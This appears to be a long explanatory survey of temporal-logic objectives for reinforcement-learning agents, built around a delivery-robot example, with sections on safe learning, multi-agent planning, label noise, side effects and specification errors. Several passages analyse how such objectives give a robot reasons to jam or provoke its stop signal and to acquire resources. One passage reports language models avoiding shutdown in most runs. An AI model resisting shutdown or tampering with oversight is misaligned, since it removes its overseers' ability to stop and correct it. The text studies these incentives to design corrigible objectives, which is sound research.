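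ACQL learns the smallest safety margin that the agent will encounter after each action. This margin is the safety value from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability with the sign reversed. The agent takes the action with the highest expected reward among those whose predicted margin is positive. The safety condition can change when the automaton changes memory state, so the method can handle a restriction that applies only until the agent reaches the first subgoal.

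Manganaris and colleagues compared ACQL with two earlier methods on a simulated point, a quadcopter and a four-legged robot. The Logical Options Framework (LOF) trains a separate policy for each subgoal and subtracts 1,000 from the reward at every unsafe step. The other method combines CRM with reward shaping and ends the episode at a violation. The table gives success rates averaged over the three robots, with five training runs for each.

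| Task | ACQL | LOF | CRM with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two targets in order | 94% | 96% | 0% |
| Two targets in any order | 97% | 90% | 21% |
| One target, with a region to avoid throughout | 93% | 8% | 3% |
| Two targets, with a region to avoid until the first | 82% | 0% | 1% |
| Two targets repeatedly, with a region to avoid throughout | 74% | 0% | 0% |

LOF did about as well as ACQL on tasks with nothing to avoid, but worse on tasks that required avoidance. ACQL's results on the fourth task were uneven. The point robot succeeded 60% of the time, and the reported spread is only possible if three training runs always succeeded and two always failed. For the last task, "success" means completing at least one round in 1,000 steps without a violation, which is a much weaker requirement than repeating the round forever.

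Without relabelling, the method's average success rate on all tasks except the repeating one fell from 91.5% to 12.9%. On tasks with something to avoid, replacing the smallest margin with an ordinary sum of costs reduced the average from 75.4% to 4.6%, even with the best of four cost limits.

These simulated worlds were open spaces, and the regions to avoid existed only in the formula. Manganaris and colleagues also trained a policy for a robot arm that had to reach three points in order inside a storage cabinet without hitting the wall or the table. The policy succeeded in all 16 simulated runs, and they then ran it on a real arm in a real cabinet with the same geometry.

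ACQL works only with deterministic Büchi automata, so it can learn G F charger but not F G charger. Its value estimates also don't fully account for what the task requires after the current subgoals, so it can make the same short-sighted choices as GenZ-LTL.

### Several agents

With several robots, the designer may also want to specify how they work together. *SpecMAGIC* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2026) adds operators for this that translate into ordinary LTL. For example, "α Req β" means ¬α U β, so β must happen, and α must not happen before it. If α is "robot 2 is at the depot" and β is "robot 1 is at the parcel tile", robot 2 must stay away from the depot until robot 1 reaches the parcel. Another operator, Sync, requires at least a given number of robots to satisfy a condition at the same step.

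In principle, a program could combine all the robots' tasks and the rules between them into one formula and extract subgoals from the formula's automaton. In Guo and colleagues' tests, this automaton had about 99 memory states for three robots and 1,789 for five. For ten robots it was too large to build, with more than 118,000 states.

SpecMAGIC extracts subgoal sequences from each part of the specification separately. A central planner then combines them at random, step by step, and rejects any combination in which one part requires something that another part forbids. For ten robots, it found a plan after exploring an average of about 13 combinations that passed this check. Each robot carries out its own subgoals with a policy based on GenZ-LTL, and the planner controls when each robot moves on to its next subgoal.

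With three robots in a version of ZoneEnv, SpecMAGIC completed 95% of tasks in which each robot had its own formula and no rules linked the robots. ACC-MARL, an earlier method based on automaton embeddings, completed 21%. On formulas with longer sequences than ACC-MARL had trained on, SpecMAGIC completed 96% and ACC-MARL 4%. However, ACC-MARL assumes that each robot can observe the full state, and here the robots had only distance sensors. When SpecMAGIC also had to follow rules about order and numbers of robots, it completed 91% of tasks with the shorter formulas and 83% with the longer ones. Success declined somewhat as Guo and colleagues added robots, partly because the robots got in each other's way more often.

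The planner is proven to return only plans that satisfy the whole specification and, if such a plan exists, to find one with probability approaching 1 as the search continues. But these guarantees cover only the sequence of subgoals, not its execution. The planner has no model of the environment, so it could send one robot into a purple zone while another still needed a green one.

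## Writing a safe objective in temporal logic

All of these methods require someone to write the formula. For the delivery robot, the designer can start with one clause and add others as faults appear, but most additions fix one fault and introduce another.

### Four clauses, one at a time

The first version is F depot, where a visit to the depot stands for a delivery. The robot reaches the depot, but the formula places no condition on the wet floor. The routes through the puddle and through the parcel tile both take two moves and satisfy the formula with probability 1, so the robot may choose either.

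The second version, F depot ∧ G ¬wet, forbids the robot from entering the puddle. With the same 0.1 risk of a skid as in earlier examples, the robot's best chance of success is now 0.9, because it has to leave the start tile once. After the delivery, its best policy is to stay at the depot until its battery runs out, because driving away would risk another skid without improving its chance of success.

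The third version adds the clause G(low → F charger), where *low* is true when the battery is below 20%. The battery drains even while the robot stands still, so the robot now has to leave the depot at some point, and its best chance of success falls to 0.81. Once it reaches the charger, it can stay there permanently. Its battery is then never low, so the robot satisfies the clause by preventing its trigger, which is what the designer wants for a battery.

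The fourth clause requires the robot to obey the stop signal. Let *halted* be true when the robot's motors are off, and suppose the signal stays on once the operator turns it on. The clause is G(stop → X halted), so the robot must be halted one step after the signal comes on and remain so. This conflicts with the third clause, because a robot halted away from the charger ends up with a low battery and no way to recharge. The designer has to change the third clause to G(low → F(charger ∨ stop)), so that the robot no longer has to charge once the signal is on. F depot seems to need a similar exemption, but that would give the robot a new reason to interfere with the signal.

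### Why the robot may interfere with the signal

The robot can satisfy the fourth clause as it satisfied the third, by preventing the trigger, but this time the designer does not want it to. Whether the robot benefits from doing so depends on how the rest of the formula treats a run in which the operator stops the robot before it delivers.

To keep the arithmetic simple, this example leaves out the wet floor and the battery. The operator turns on the signal before the delivery with probability 0.2 and otherwise never does. If nobody stops the robot, it delivers with probability 0.9. The robot could prevent the signal by jamming its receiver, or cause it by blocking a doorway until the operator loses patience. The table gives the satisfaction probability for two versions of the objective.

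| What the robot does | "Deliver, and halt if stopped": F depot ∧ G(stop → X halted) | "Deliver or be stopped, and halt if stopped": F(depot ∨ stop) ∧ G(stop → X halted) |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the signal alone | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92 |
| Prevents the signal | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Causes the signal | 0 | 1 |

With the first formula, the robot fails if the stop signal comes on before the delivery, because halting prevents the delivery and driving on disobeys the signal. The robot therefore gains by jamming the signal, even if this makes the delivery somewhat less reliable. Once the signal is on, obeying and disobeying are both worth 0, so the robot has no reason to halt.

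The second formula is also satisfied if the robot receives a stop signal and halts. The robot no longer gains by preventing the signal, and it has a reason to obey if the signal comes. But its best strategy is now to cause the signal to be sent.

No choice of formula avoids both incentives in this example. If q is the probability of a stop, v is the value of being stopped and p is the value of carrying on, the robot's expected value is qv + (1 − q)p, which is independent of q only if v = p. A formula gives each trajectory a value of 0 or 1, so v is 0 or 1 for a robot that halts, while p is 0.9.

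*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a general theorem of this kind, which Elliott Thornley proved in 2024. Under conditions such as transitive preferences, an agent that prefers the outcome it expects if nobody presses its shutdown button will try to stop anyone from pressing it, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to get it pressed. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis of shutdown, Thornley's theorems show that such agents often do this even when they must sacrifice something to do so.

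### Removing the incentive

*Human Control* (2023) describes one remedy, called utility indifference, which gives the agent a reward equal to what it loses by being stopped, so that it neither seeks nor avoids shutdown. In the example, a stop would have to be worth 0.9, which requires a reward rather than a formula. The paper also points out that, as a side effect, the agent plans as if it could never be stopped. A delivery robot that planned this way would have no reason to keep its receiver working.

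A formula can instead forbid interference directly, with a clause such as G ¬tamper. Both kinds of interference then score 0, and with the first formula the robot does best by leaving the signal alone, which scores 0.72. Thornley's theorem does not apply here, because it assumes that the agent cares about interference only for its consequences. But the labelling function has to recognise every form of tampering, and the robot can lower the chance of a stop in ways that hardly count as tampering, such as hurrying to the depot before the operator can react.

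Another approach requires that a stop always remain possible. Researchers ran into the underlying problem in reactive synthesis, where a program builds a policy from a formula and a known model of the environment. The formula usually has the form "if the environment behaves as assumed, the system meets its guarantees", so a system can satisfy it by making the assumption false. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) gives an example with two robots in a maze of six cells. Each robot has two corners to visit repeatedly, and the first has to succeed only if the second does. A standard tool produced a policy in which the first robot stays in one of the second robot's corners, which makes the formula true even though neither robot does its job.

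Their solution adds a requirement that, after every finite history, the environment must still have some way to fulfil the assumption. For the stop signal, this would mean the operator can always still turn it on. Like Skalse and Abate's example of always being able to return to the start, this requirement concerns what could happen, so no LTL formula can express it. The synthesis algorithm has to enforce it separately, and Majumdar and colleagues' does so without raising the usual order of running time. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) had already argued that "be correct" and "cooperate" are separate aims, and *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* (2015) ranks policies by how far they cooperate. The requirement is weak, though, because a robot that leaves the operator a one-in-a-million chance of getting the signal through still meets it.

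### What the formula makes easier

A few lines of arithmetic were enough to find the fault in "deliver, and halt if stopped", because the task and the stopping rule are separate clauses. In a reward function, the same incentive would depend on several numbers, and changing any of them could create or remove it.

A formula also prevents the robot from risking a constraint violation to save time, which it might do if the penalty were too small. Under F depot ∧ G ¬wet, arriving ten steps sooner doesn't raise the probability of satisfying the formula, so it can't make up for any risk of getting wet.

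The designer can change one clause without changing the others, and a program then rebuilds the automaton. A formula-conditioned policy may follow the new formula without retraining. However, clauses that are written separately can still interact in the behaviour they produce. Adding the stop clause to the robot's objective required rewriting the battery clause, and adding the battery clause lowered the highest achievable probability of staying dry.

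Another reason to prefer logical specifications, according to Alur and colleagues, is that someone can independently check whether the finished policy satisfies them. A monitor could catch the robot touching the wet floor or driving on after a stop, since both clauses are safety properties. If a model of the system is available, a model checker can examine all the system's possible behaviours before anyone runs it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes AgentProof, a tool that does something similar for the workflow graphs of language-model agents. In a sample of 18 workflows, 55% violated a policy about human approval. The check takes under a second for graphs of up to 5,000 nodes, but it works only if the workflow is fixed in advance.

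### One probability for all the clauses

An agent that maximises the probability of satisfying the whole formula no longer treats the task and the constraint separately. A robot at the start tile could be certain of staying dry by never moving, but it accepts a 19% risk of getting wet because staying dry without delivering anything also violates the formula. *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* makes the same point about "reach the goal while avoiding hazards", which is false if either part is false.

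Failure is also permanent, so crossing one puddle is as bad as crossing a thousand. Once the robot has touched the wet floor, even by skidding in the first minute, the objective gives it no reason to obey the stop signal for the rest of the run. The run counts as a failure whether or not it obeys.

The designer can also ask for too much. Suppose the designer replaces F depot with G F depot, which requires the robot to keep delivering forever, and nobody ever stops the robot. It must keep leaving the depot to recharge, and each departure risks a skid, so every policy has probability 0 of satisfying the whole formula. The most careful policy then scores the same as one that drives straight into the puddle.

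These problems suggest ranking the clauses by priority. Under a **lexicographic** objective, the agent first maximises the probability of the most important clause, then uses the second clause to choose among the policies that achieve that maximum, and so on. A wet robot would still have a reason to obey, because obedience is a separate clause in the ranking. But if "stay dry" ranks strictly above "deliver", the robot never leaves the start tile, because even a tiny risk of a skid outweighs any delivery. To avoid this, the designer could set a threshold, requiring the robot to stay dry with probability at least 0.8 and then maximise deliveries, much as Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' shield allows a limited risk.

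Ranking obedience first still doesn't stop the tampering. A robot that jams its receiver never disobeys a signal, so it scores 1 on the obedience clause, just like a robot that leaves the receiver alone and halts when told to. The delivery clause then breaks the tie in favour of jamming. The objective therefore needs a separate clause, ranked above delivery, that protects access to the signal.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes an objective with this structure. Its five parts, in order of priority, are deferring to the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. In the simplest version, the agent can act without asking, wait for the human's decision, or switch itself off. Waiting scores +1 on the first part and the other two actions score −1, which removes the reward for bypassing the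 human and for seeking shutdown.

Nayebi proves that the best policy in this one-round game always waits and leaves the switch working. An extension to several rounds bounds the probability of a violation when the agent has learned the five scores imperfectly. The paper also proves that no single reward, summed with a discount, meets all of its shutdown requirements in every environment of a certain kind, where the agent has a way to tamper with its reward. But waiting for the human's decision helps only if the human makes good decisions. Nayebi shows that an agent can meet the shutdown requirements and still do more harm than good, and rules this out by assuming, among other things, an overseer who stops the agent whenever stopping is better.

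In general, a single score cannot represent a strict ranking of objectives. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a case with two objectives in which no function of their values reproduces the priority order. A standard argument by contradiction shows why. If such a function existed, the scores for each value of the first objective would span an interval as the second objective varied, and the intervals for different values could not overlap. Every interval contains a fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as real numbers, which is impossible because there are fewer.

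A weighted sum is enough for Nayebi because the task's score has a known upper limit. The weight on deference only has to exceed the most the agent could gain elsewhere by not deferring. Another option is an algorithm that keeps the objectives separate, as in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (2023) combines temporal requirements with a reward to optimise, and cites earlier work on ranking several temporal objectives.

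### Maintenance goals that never end

The battery clause has no end date, so the robot needs access to a charger for as long as it runs. Suppose that every year it has a 1% chance of losing this access for good, perhaps because the building closes. Over an endless run it will certainly lose access, so the probability of satisfying the clause by charging is 0. Cutting the risk to 0.001% a year leaves that probability at 0. But if the risk starts at 10% and the robot halves it every year, the probability that it keeps access forever is about 81%.

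An agent that maximises this probability therefore has a reason to keep making its position more secure, for example by acquiring spare chargers or control over the power supply. Discounting would limit how much the agent gains from such precautions, though it is a defect when the designer means "forever". A deadline, as in "keep the battery charged until the end of the shift", would also limit this gain.

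Interruption can undermine a goal of this kind. If the battery clause has no exception for a stop, the robot has a reason to resist being switched off. If the clause includes the exception, as in F(charger ∨ stop), a stop counts as success, and the robot's surest way to satisfy the clause forever is to provoke one.

This is a special case of **instrumental convergence**, an argument that Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom made about goals in general. Staying in operation and acquiring resources help with a wide range of final goals, so agents with very different goals may pursue both. Thorstad replies that an agent may also have goals that conflict with self-preservation, such as respecting human preferences, and that the argument then depends on how much weight each goal has. This is little reassurance when an agent's only objective is a formula, because the agent has no other goals unless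 the designer writes them in.

Some theorems support the general argument by showing that most possible reward functions favour keeping options open. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that what happens under most goals is weak evidence of how a particular agent will behave. When the objective is a written formula, the designer can work out its incentives directly, as in the table above, without relying on a claim about most goals. Those incentives can also favour shutdown. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an agent that heads for a shutdown state because its reward is zero there and negative everywhere else.

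Another reply, which Thorstad uses against Thornley's theorem, is that an agent unsure of what people want should treat a request to stop as evidence that carrying on would be harmful. An agent that maximises the probability of a fixed formula can't reason this way, because the request gives it no new information about its objective. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that even an uncertain agent may ignore instructions to shut down if its model of human preferences contains a mistake, such as a reward with the wrong sign.

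Cullen and colleagues train agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. Such an agent picks at random among the lengths available, so it doesn't try to prolong its run. Thorstad objects to how much the agent gives up. In one small grid, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that extends it to five. The trained agent passes up the longer run about half the time, however many coins it could collect there.

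### Temporal rules for language-model agents

The order of priority among instructions also matters for language models that act through software tools. In an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, which Thorstad discusses, thirteen models were solving maths problems when they saw a notice that asking for the next problem would lead to their being shut down. Three models from 2025 avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. One of them, Grok 4, still avoided it in 67% of runs when the instructions made clear that it should allow the shutdown even if this interrupted its task, but in only 2% when they gave shutdown priority over everything else. Thorstad thinks the results partly reflect unclear instructions, since other researchers eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply.

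Developers have also begun to write temporal rules that a separate program enforces. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system for agents that call tools, such as a function that looks up a customer's order. Its rules include "before" rules, such as confirming the customer's identity before opening an order, and "after" rules, such as closing a file after opening it. Rules can also refer to stored data, for instance to check that a refund goes to the original payment method.

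Agent-C keeps a log of the tool calls so far. When the model proposes a new call, a logic solver checks whether the log with that call added could still be extended to satisfy every rule. If not, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. In Alpern and Schneider's terms, Agent-C blocks any call that would complete a bad prefix.

Kamath and colleagues tested it on simulated customer service, with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Conformance is the share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule, and success is the share in which it broke no rule and also completed the task correctly.

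| Model and setting | Conformance without Agent-C | Success without Agent-C | Success with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

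With Agent-C, conformance was 100% in every case. The success rates are more informative, because the system enforces the same policies that the test measures. They rose because the model got another chance to find a permitted action. In another 17 retail tasks, where the user tried to get the agent to break the rules, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request 29% of the time without Agent-C and never with it.

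The guarantee is weaker for "after" rules. An agent that has opened a file can always close it later, so the solver never blocks a call because the file is still open. If the agent ends the session without closing the file, Agent-C records an error, and the proof of compliance does not cover such sessions. The solver also checks only whether a compliant continuation is logically possible, not whether the tools will allow it.

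Writing the rules may now require less expertise. Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the retail policy from English into rules, and a small model did exactly as well under those rules as under the hand-written ones. Dantas and colleagues report much worse results on a harder task, in which models translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal planning language. GPT-4o produced valid syntax 96.1% of the time but captured the right meaning only 24.8% of the time, and the best specially trained model captured it 34.2% of the time.

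Blocking bad actions can also leave an agent unable to finish its work. Dantas and colleagues describe a study on the same family of customer service tasks in which a safety system intercepted up to 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they kept trying other forbidden routes, such as making up customer identifiers. The study tested two fairly small models, and Dantas and colleagues give its finding their lowest certainty rating. They give the same rating to the claim that enforcing temporal rules achieves full conformance, which is based on results from Agent-C and one other system.

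## When a satisfied formula is not what was wanted

Shields, monitors and model checkers compare behaviour with the designer's formula, using the labels the sensors supply. The delivery robot can pass all these checks and still do something the designer wanted to prevent. The detector may miss a puddle, the formula may lack a proposition for the thing the robot breaks, or the formula may not mean what the designer intended.

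### Detectors that miss things

On a real robot, the labelling function would be a moisture sensor or an image classifier, and it would make mistakes. Suppose the robot has a wheel dryer and the rule G(wet → X dryer), which requires it to run the dryer one step after any contact with the wet floor. If the detector misses each contact independently with probability 2%, a run with 100 contacts has a 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87% chance of including at least one miss. After a missed contact, the robot drives on with wet wheels, and its automaton registers no violation.

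For G ¬wet, one detected contact is enough to record the failure, so misses matter most when contacts are rare. False alarms are a bigger problem because failure is permanent. If the detector gives a false alarm on one dry step in 1,000, about 63% of runs that stay dry for 1,000 steps still end up in *failed*. Once in *failed*, the robot has no reason to avoid real puddles.

Errors may also be systematic. If the detector always misses clear water on dark tiles, the robot can cross such puddles without losing reward. If the puddles lie on a shortcut, the robot may even learn to cross them during training.

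### Keeping track of progress with unreliable labels

Instead of accepting every detection as fact, an agent can treat it as evidence. Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, do this with Bayes' rule. Suppose the robot touches the wet floor on 5% of steps, and the detector catches 98% of contacts but also gives a false alarm on 2% of dry steps. When it reports a contact, the probability of a real one is

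0.05 × 0.98 / (0.05 × 0.98 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 72%

The agent then assigns a probability to each memory state of its reward machine, and the policy receives these probabilities as input.

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) extends this method, Prob-IRM, which also learns the reward machine from noisy labels. Prob-IRM searches for a simple machine that explains most of the observed runs, and may leave some unexplained if explaining them would make the machine too complicated. The paper tests the method in a grid-world office and in a continuous world of moving coloured balls, with sensor accuracies of 100%, 90% and 80%. In the main tests, only the sensors for the first events in each task were noisy.

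Prob-IRM did about as well as an agent with a correct handwritten machine on most tasks, though it took longer to train. An earlier learner that treats every label as correct solved the office tasks with perfect sensors but did much worse with noisy ones. With 80% accurate sensors, Prob-IRM learned to visit up to three locations in order, began to struggle with four and did very badly with five. If each of five detections is right with probability 0.8, all five are right only about a third of the time, so the learner gets few clean examples of success.

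In another test, Parac and colleagues replaced the artificial noise with trained classifiers. They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines misses and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The average was 0.95 for the mail but only 0.59 for the decorations, which the agent had to avoid. Both Prob-IRM and the agent with the handwritten machine fell short of their best performance with these classifiers.

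Two assumptions limit what this method can do for safety. The first is that the agent always knows for certain whether a run has ended in success or failure. This is plausible for a robot that falls over, but not for one that crosses a puddle without detecting it. The second is that repeated readings are independent. In an example from Parac and colleagues, a reading at the coffee machine gives the agent a 65% belief that it has coffee. If the agent stands still and gets the same reading twice more, its belief rises to 88% and then 96%, although it has learned nothing new. They found that this had little practical effect in their experiments.

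### Learning what the propositions look like

An agent that sees only images must first learn which of them show a puddle. In *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*, Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026) train a labelling network together with a formula-conditioned policy. The agent knows the formula and, as in LTL2Action, gets a reward of 1 for satisfying it and −1 for violating it. For each image, the labelling network estimates the probability that each proposition is true, and a differentiable version of the formula's automaton uses these probabilities to predict rewards. Training adjusts the labelling network to reduce the difference between predicted and actual rewards.

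In a grid world based on Minecraft, learned labels worked almost as well as true ones. On tasks that required avoiding something throughout, the average return was 0.990 with learned labels and 0.992 with true labels, out of a maximum of 1. In a continuous world with coloured zones, the network labelled over 95% of observations correctly, but the policy failed on the avoidance tasks. It also failed with the true labels, so labelling was not the main obstacle there.

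Rewards don't always determine which labels a network should learn. If every training formula forbids both wet floor and broken glass, a network that confuses the two still predicts every reward correctly. The mistake matters only when an operator gives the robot a formula that forbids only one of them. Researchers call wrong labellings that fit all the rewards reasoning shortcuts. Pannacci and colleagues reduce their number by training on 10,000 different formulas.

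The method also needs a way to calculate those rewards. In a simulator, a program can calculate them from the true labels. On a real robot, a person or another sensor would have to judge whether each run satisfied its formula, so the method needs a reliable judge of whole runs in place of a detector for each proposition.

### Hazards outside the vocabulary

Even perfect labels cover only the propositions the designer thought of. Suppose a vase stands on the empty tile of the delivery robot's grid and breaks if the robot drives there. The task is now to take the parcel to the charger without touching the wet floor, written F(parcel ∧ F charger) ∧ G ¬wet. Each move off a tile next to the wet floor still has a 0.1 risk of a skid.

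From the parcel tile, the robot can go through the depot, which is next to the wet floor, or across the tile with the vase. The first route satisfies the formula with probability 0.81 and the second with probability 0.9, so the robot takes the second and breaks the vase. The formula omits the vase, and its clause about the wet floor leads the robot to choose the route that breaks it. Adding G ¬vase would fix this, but it wouldn't protect other objects that the formula omits.

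Side-effect penalties are meant to cover harms that nobody has named. Krakovna and colleagues proposed one such penalty, relative reachability, in 2018. It compares the current state with the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. In its simplest form, the penalty is the share of all states that the agent could have reached from that other state but cannot reach from the current one.

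In this example, a state consists of the robot's tile and whether the vase is intact. There are 11 possible states, because the vase can't be intact while the robot is on the vase's tile. A robot that stays at the start can still reach all 11. Once it has broken the vase, it can reach only the six with a broken vase, so the penalty is 5/11, or about 0.45. If the robot receives this penalty at the end of the run and gives up after a skid, the route across the vase scores 0.9 × (1 − 5/11), or about 0.49. The route through the depot still scores 0.81, so the robot avoids breaking the vase even though no proposition refers to it.

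But the robot can drive into a puddle and out again without losing access to any state, so the penalty does not account for the wet floor.

| What the robot does | G ¬wet | Reachability penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Crosses a puddle and drives on | forbids it | ignores it |
| Breaks the vase | ignores it | penalises it |
| Breaks something that the state description omits | ignores it | ignores it |
| Cuts open a parcel, as the customer asked | ignores it | penalises it |

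The penalty therefore still depends on a vocabulary, the variables that make up the state. That vocabulary is usually larger than a list of propositions, particularly if the state is a camera image, but with images the agent has to work out which differences matter. Attainable utility preservation, a related method from Turner and colleagues, instead penalises changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals, but it can miss harms that affect none of those goals.

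A designer can use a formula for known hazards and a side-effect penalty for the rest. But the designer must then choose a weight for the penalty, which brings back the trade-offs that the formula was supposed to avoid. If the weight is below about 0.2, the robot in this example breaks the vase again.

### How people misread formulas

The designer may also know exactly what the robot should do and still write the wrong formula. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studies such mistakes. The research began after a roboticist made an error while introducing LTL in a talk and nobody in the audience corrected it. First, 90 students wrote and answered questions about LTL. The researchers then used the questions that revealed the most confusion to test three more groups.

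| Participants | Wrong when translating LTL into English | Wrong when translating English into LTL |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers with LTL experience | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud | 24% | 47% |

These rates may overstate how often people make mistakes in ordinary work, because the questions were chosen to expose them. But the formulas were very short, and the students had recently taken classes on LTL.

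The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out "always". For the delivery robot, this would mean writing stop → F charger instead of G(stop → F charger). The robot could then ignore every stop signal after step 0.

When reading formulas, about half of the 57 students forgot that φ U ψ requires ψ to happen eventually. A designer who misreads ¬wet U depot in this way would expect it to accept a robot that waits at the start forever, and might add an unnecessary clause or reject a correct formula.

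Checking a finished specification is a different task, because the reader has to consider every trajectory it allows. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Participants saw a grid-based game of capture the flag and a specification in signal temporal logic, the version with measured values and time limits. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win the game. If not, they had to say whether no plan could meet it or some plans that met it would lose.

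On average, participants answered 45% of the questions correctly. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards approval, and were usually right about valid specifications but usually wrong about those that allowed a losing plan. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan.

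Translating the symbols into English did not measurably improve accuracy, although participants preferred it. Participants familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but they were just as confident when they were wrong. Siu and colleagues reviewed 25 papers that called temporal-logic specifications interpretable, and none had tested that claim on anyone other than its authors. Their participants were new to the game and had little practice, so trained engineers who know their system might do better.

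More encouraging evidence comes from *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), in which people with no training in logic used an interface to search for examples of an agent's behaviour. They were good at both reading and writing the underlying temporal-logic queries, though some ignored constraints on what could happen along the way. Their task was easier than writing a safety specification in one important respect, because a query is useful if it finds relevant examples, whereas a specification has to exclude every bad behaviour.

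### Translation by language models

Language models can now write the formula from an English description, which removes many mistakes in notation. But a model can produce valid syntax far more often than the right meaning, as the planning results reported by Dantas and colleagues show. *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard* (Danso and colleagues, 2026) evaluates language models on LTL translation.

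A good tool can still help considerably. *PAT-Agent* (2025) describes a language model system that helps users write models and properties for a model checker. In a study of 20 people with two to eight years of computer science experience, those who used it wrote 99.6% of their properties correctly, significantly more than the control group. The study covered four systems with known correct answers, so it doesn't show how well the tool works when the requirements are vague.

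Without a known answer, someone has to check the translation. One automatic method, round-trip validation, translates the specification back and compares the result with the original. Another, voting, generates several specifications and accepts the most common one. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) tested both on formal specifications in general. Round-trip validation accepted a specification for 64.6% of tasks in one set of results and 52.0% in another, and voting accepted one for 73.3% and 48.8%. Correct candidates were available for far fewer tasks, so both methods must have accepted many wrong specifications. The paper's own stricter method accepted one for only 29.8% and 8.8% of tasks, leaving most without a specification.

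Human review isn't a reliable substitute. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 86 people judged whether logical conditions correctly described what a function does. The conditions had no temporal operators, which are one of the main sources of confusion in LTL.

### Inferring the goal from behaviour

Another option is to infer the goal from an expert's behaviour instead of writing it. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, infer both the reward machine's memory states and the labelling function without seeing any rewards or labels. They use the fact that an expert who acts differently in the same place must be remembering something different. For example, if a robot on the parcel tile sometimes heads for the depot and sometimes for the charger, depending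 on where it has been, those two histories must lead to different memory states. A logic solver then searches for reward machines and labellings in which every such pair of histories leads to different memory states.

In principle, the solver may need histories as long as the number of environment states times the square of the largest possible number of memory states. For 16 cells and four memory states, this is 256 steps. In practice, nine steps were enough for a robot patrolling four rooms, but they produced 414 million pairs of histories to distinguish. Shehab and colleagues therefore developed a version that queries only the pairs that split the remaining candidates most evenly. With 250 queries at each history length, it found the right solutions in 96.6% of 30 trials by length 13, using about 292,000 pairs.

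The patrol task still had 36 solutions, and a task with a pickup point, a drop-off point and a danger zone had 12. Each task's solutions differ only in the names of the labels and memory states, so they describe the same task. But the names matter to someone who wants to reuse the result. The method can find that four cells belong together and that the expert avoids them, but not that they are dangerous, or why.

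Behaviour can also leave the task ambiguous. Parac and colleagues give the example of an office that the agent can reach only by passing the coffee machine. A learner will infer the goal "reach the office" from successful runs and leave out the coffee. If someone later opens a second door, an agent with that goal will arrive without coffee. Shehab and colleagues' method also assumes a small discrete environment and access to the expert's exact action probabilities. In practice, a learner would have to estimate these probabilities from a limited number of runs.

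### Asking a person to judge runs

People may find it easier to judge one run than to write a formula that covers all of them. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) describes a program that learns formulas about finite trajectories from such judgments. The program first lists every formula up to a certain size that agrees with the runs a person has already judged. It then finds a run that satisfies either its current best guess or a rival formula, but not both, and asks the person whether that run is acceptable, so that either answer eliminates one of the two.

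In one example, a user wants every pickup to be followed by a delivery before any other pickup. The program's current guess at the formula allows a second pickup before the delivery, so it shows the user a run with two pickups followed by one delivery. The user rejects the run, and the program switches to the correct formula.

Roy and Huang tested the program on 36 target formulas. It identified all of them when it ran until it could not distinguish any remaining candidate from its guess. This took an average of 16.2 judgements when any sequence of events could occur, and 12.5 when runs had to be possible in a particular environment. Both averages include an initial sample of ten runs. The program considered up to 5.1 million candidate formulas.

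The program can't distinguish formulas that differ only on impossible runs. In a taxi simulation, it couldn't tell "reach the destination" from "pick up the passenger, then reach the destination", because the simulator counts an arrival only with the passenger on board. As with the office and the coffee machine, the difference could matter if the environment changed.

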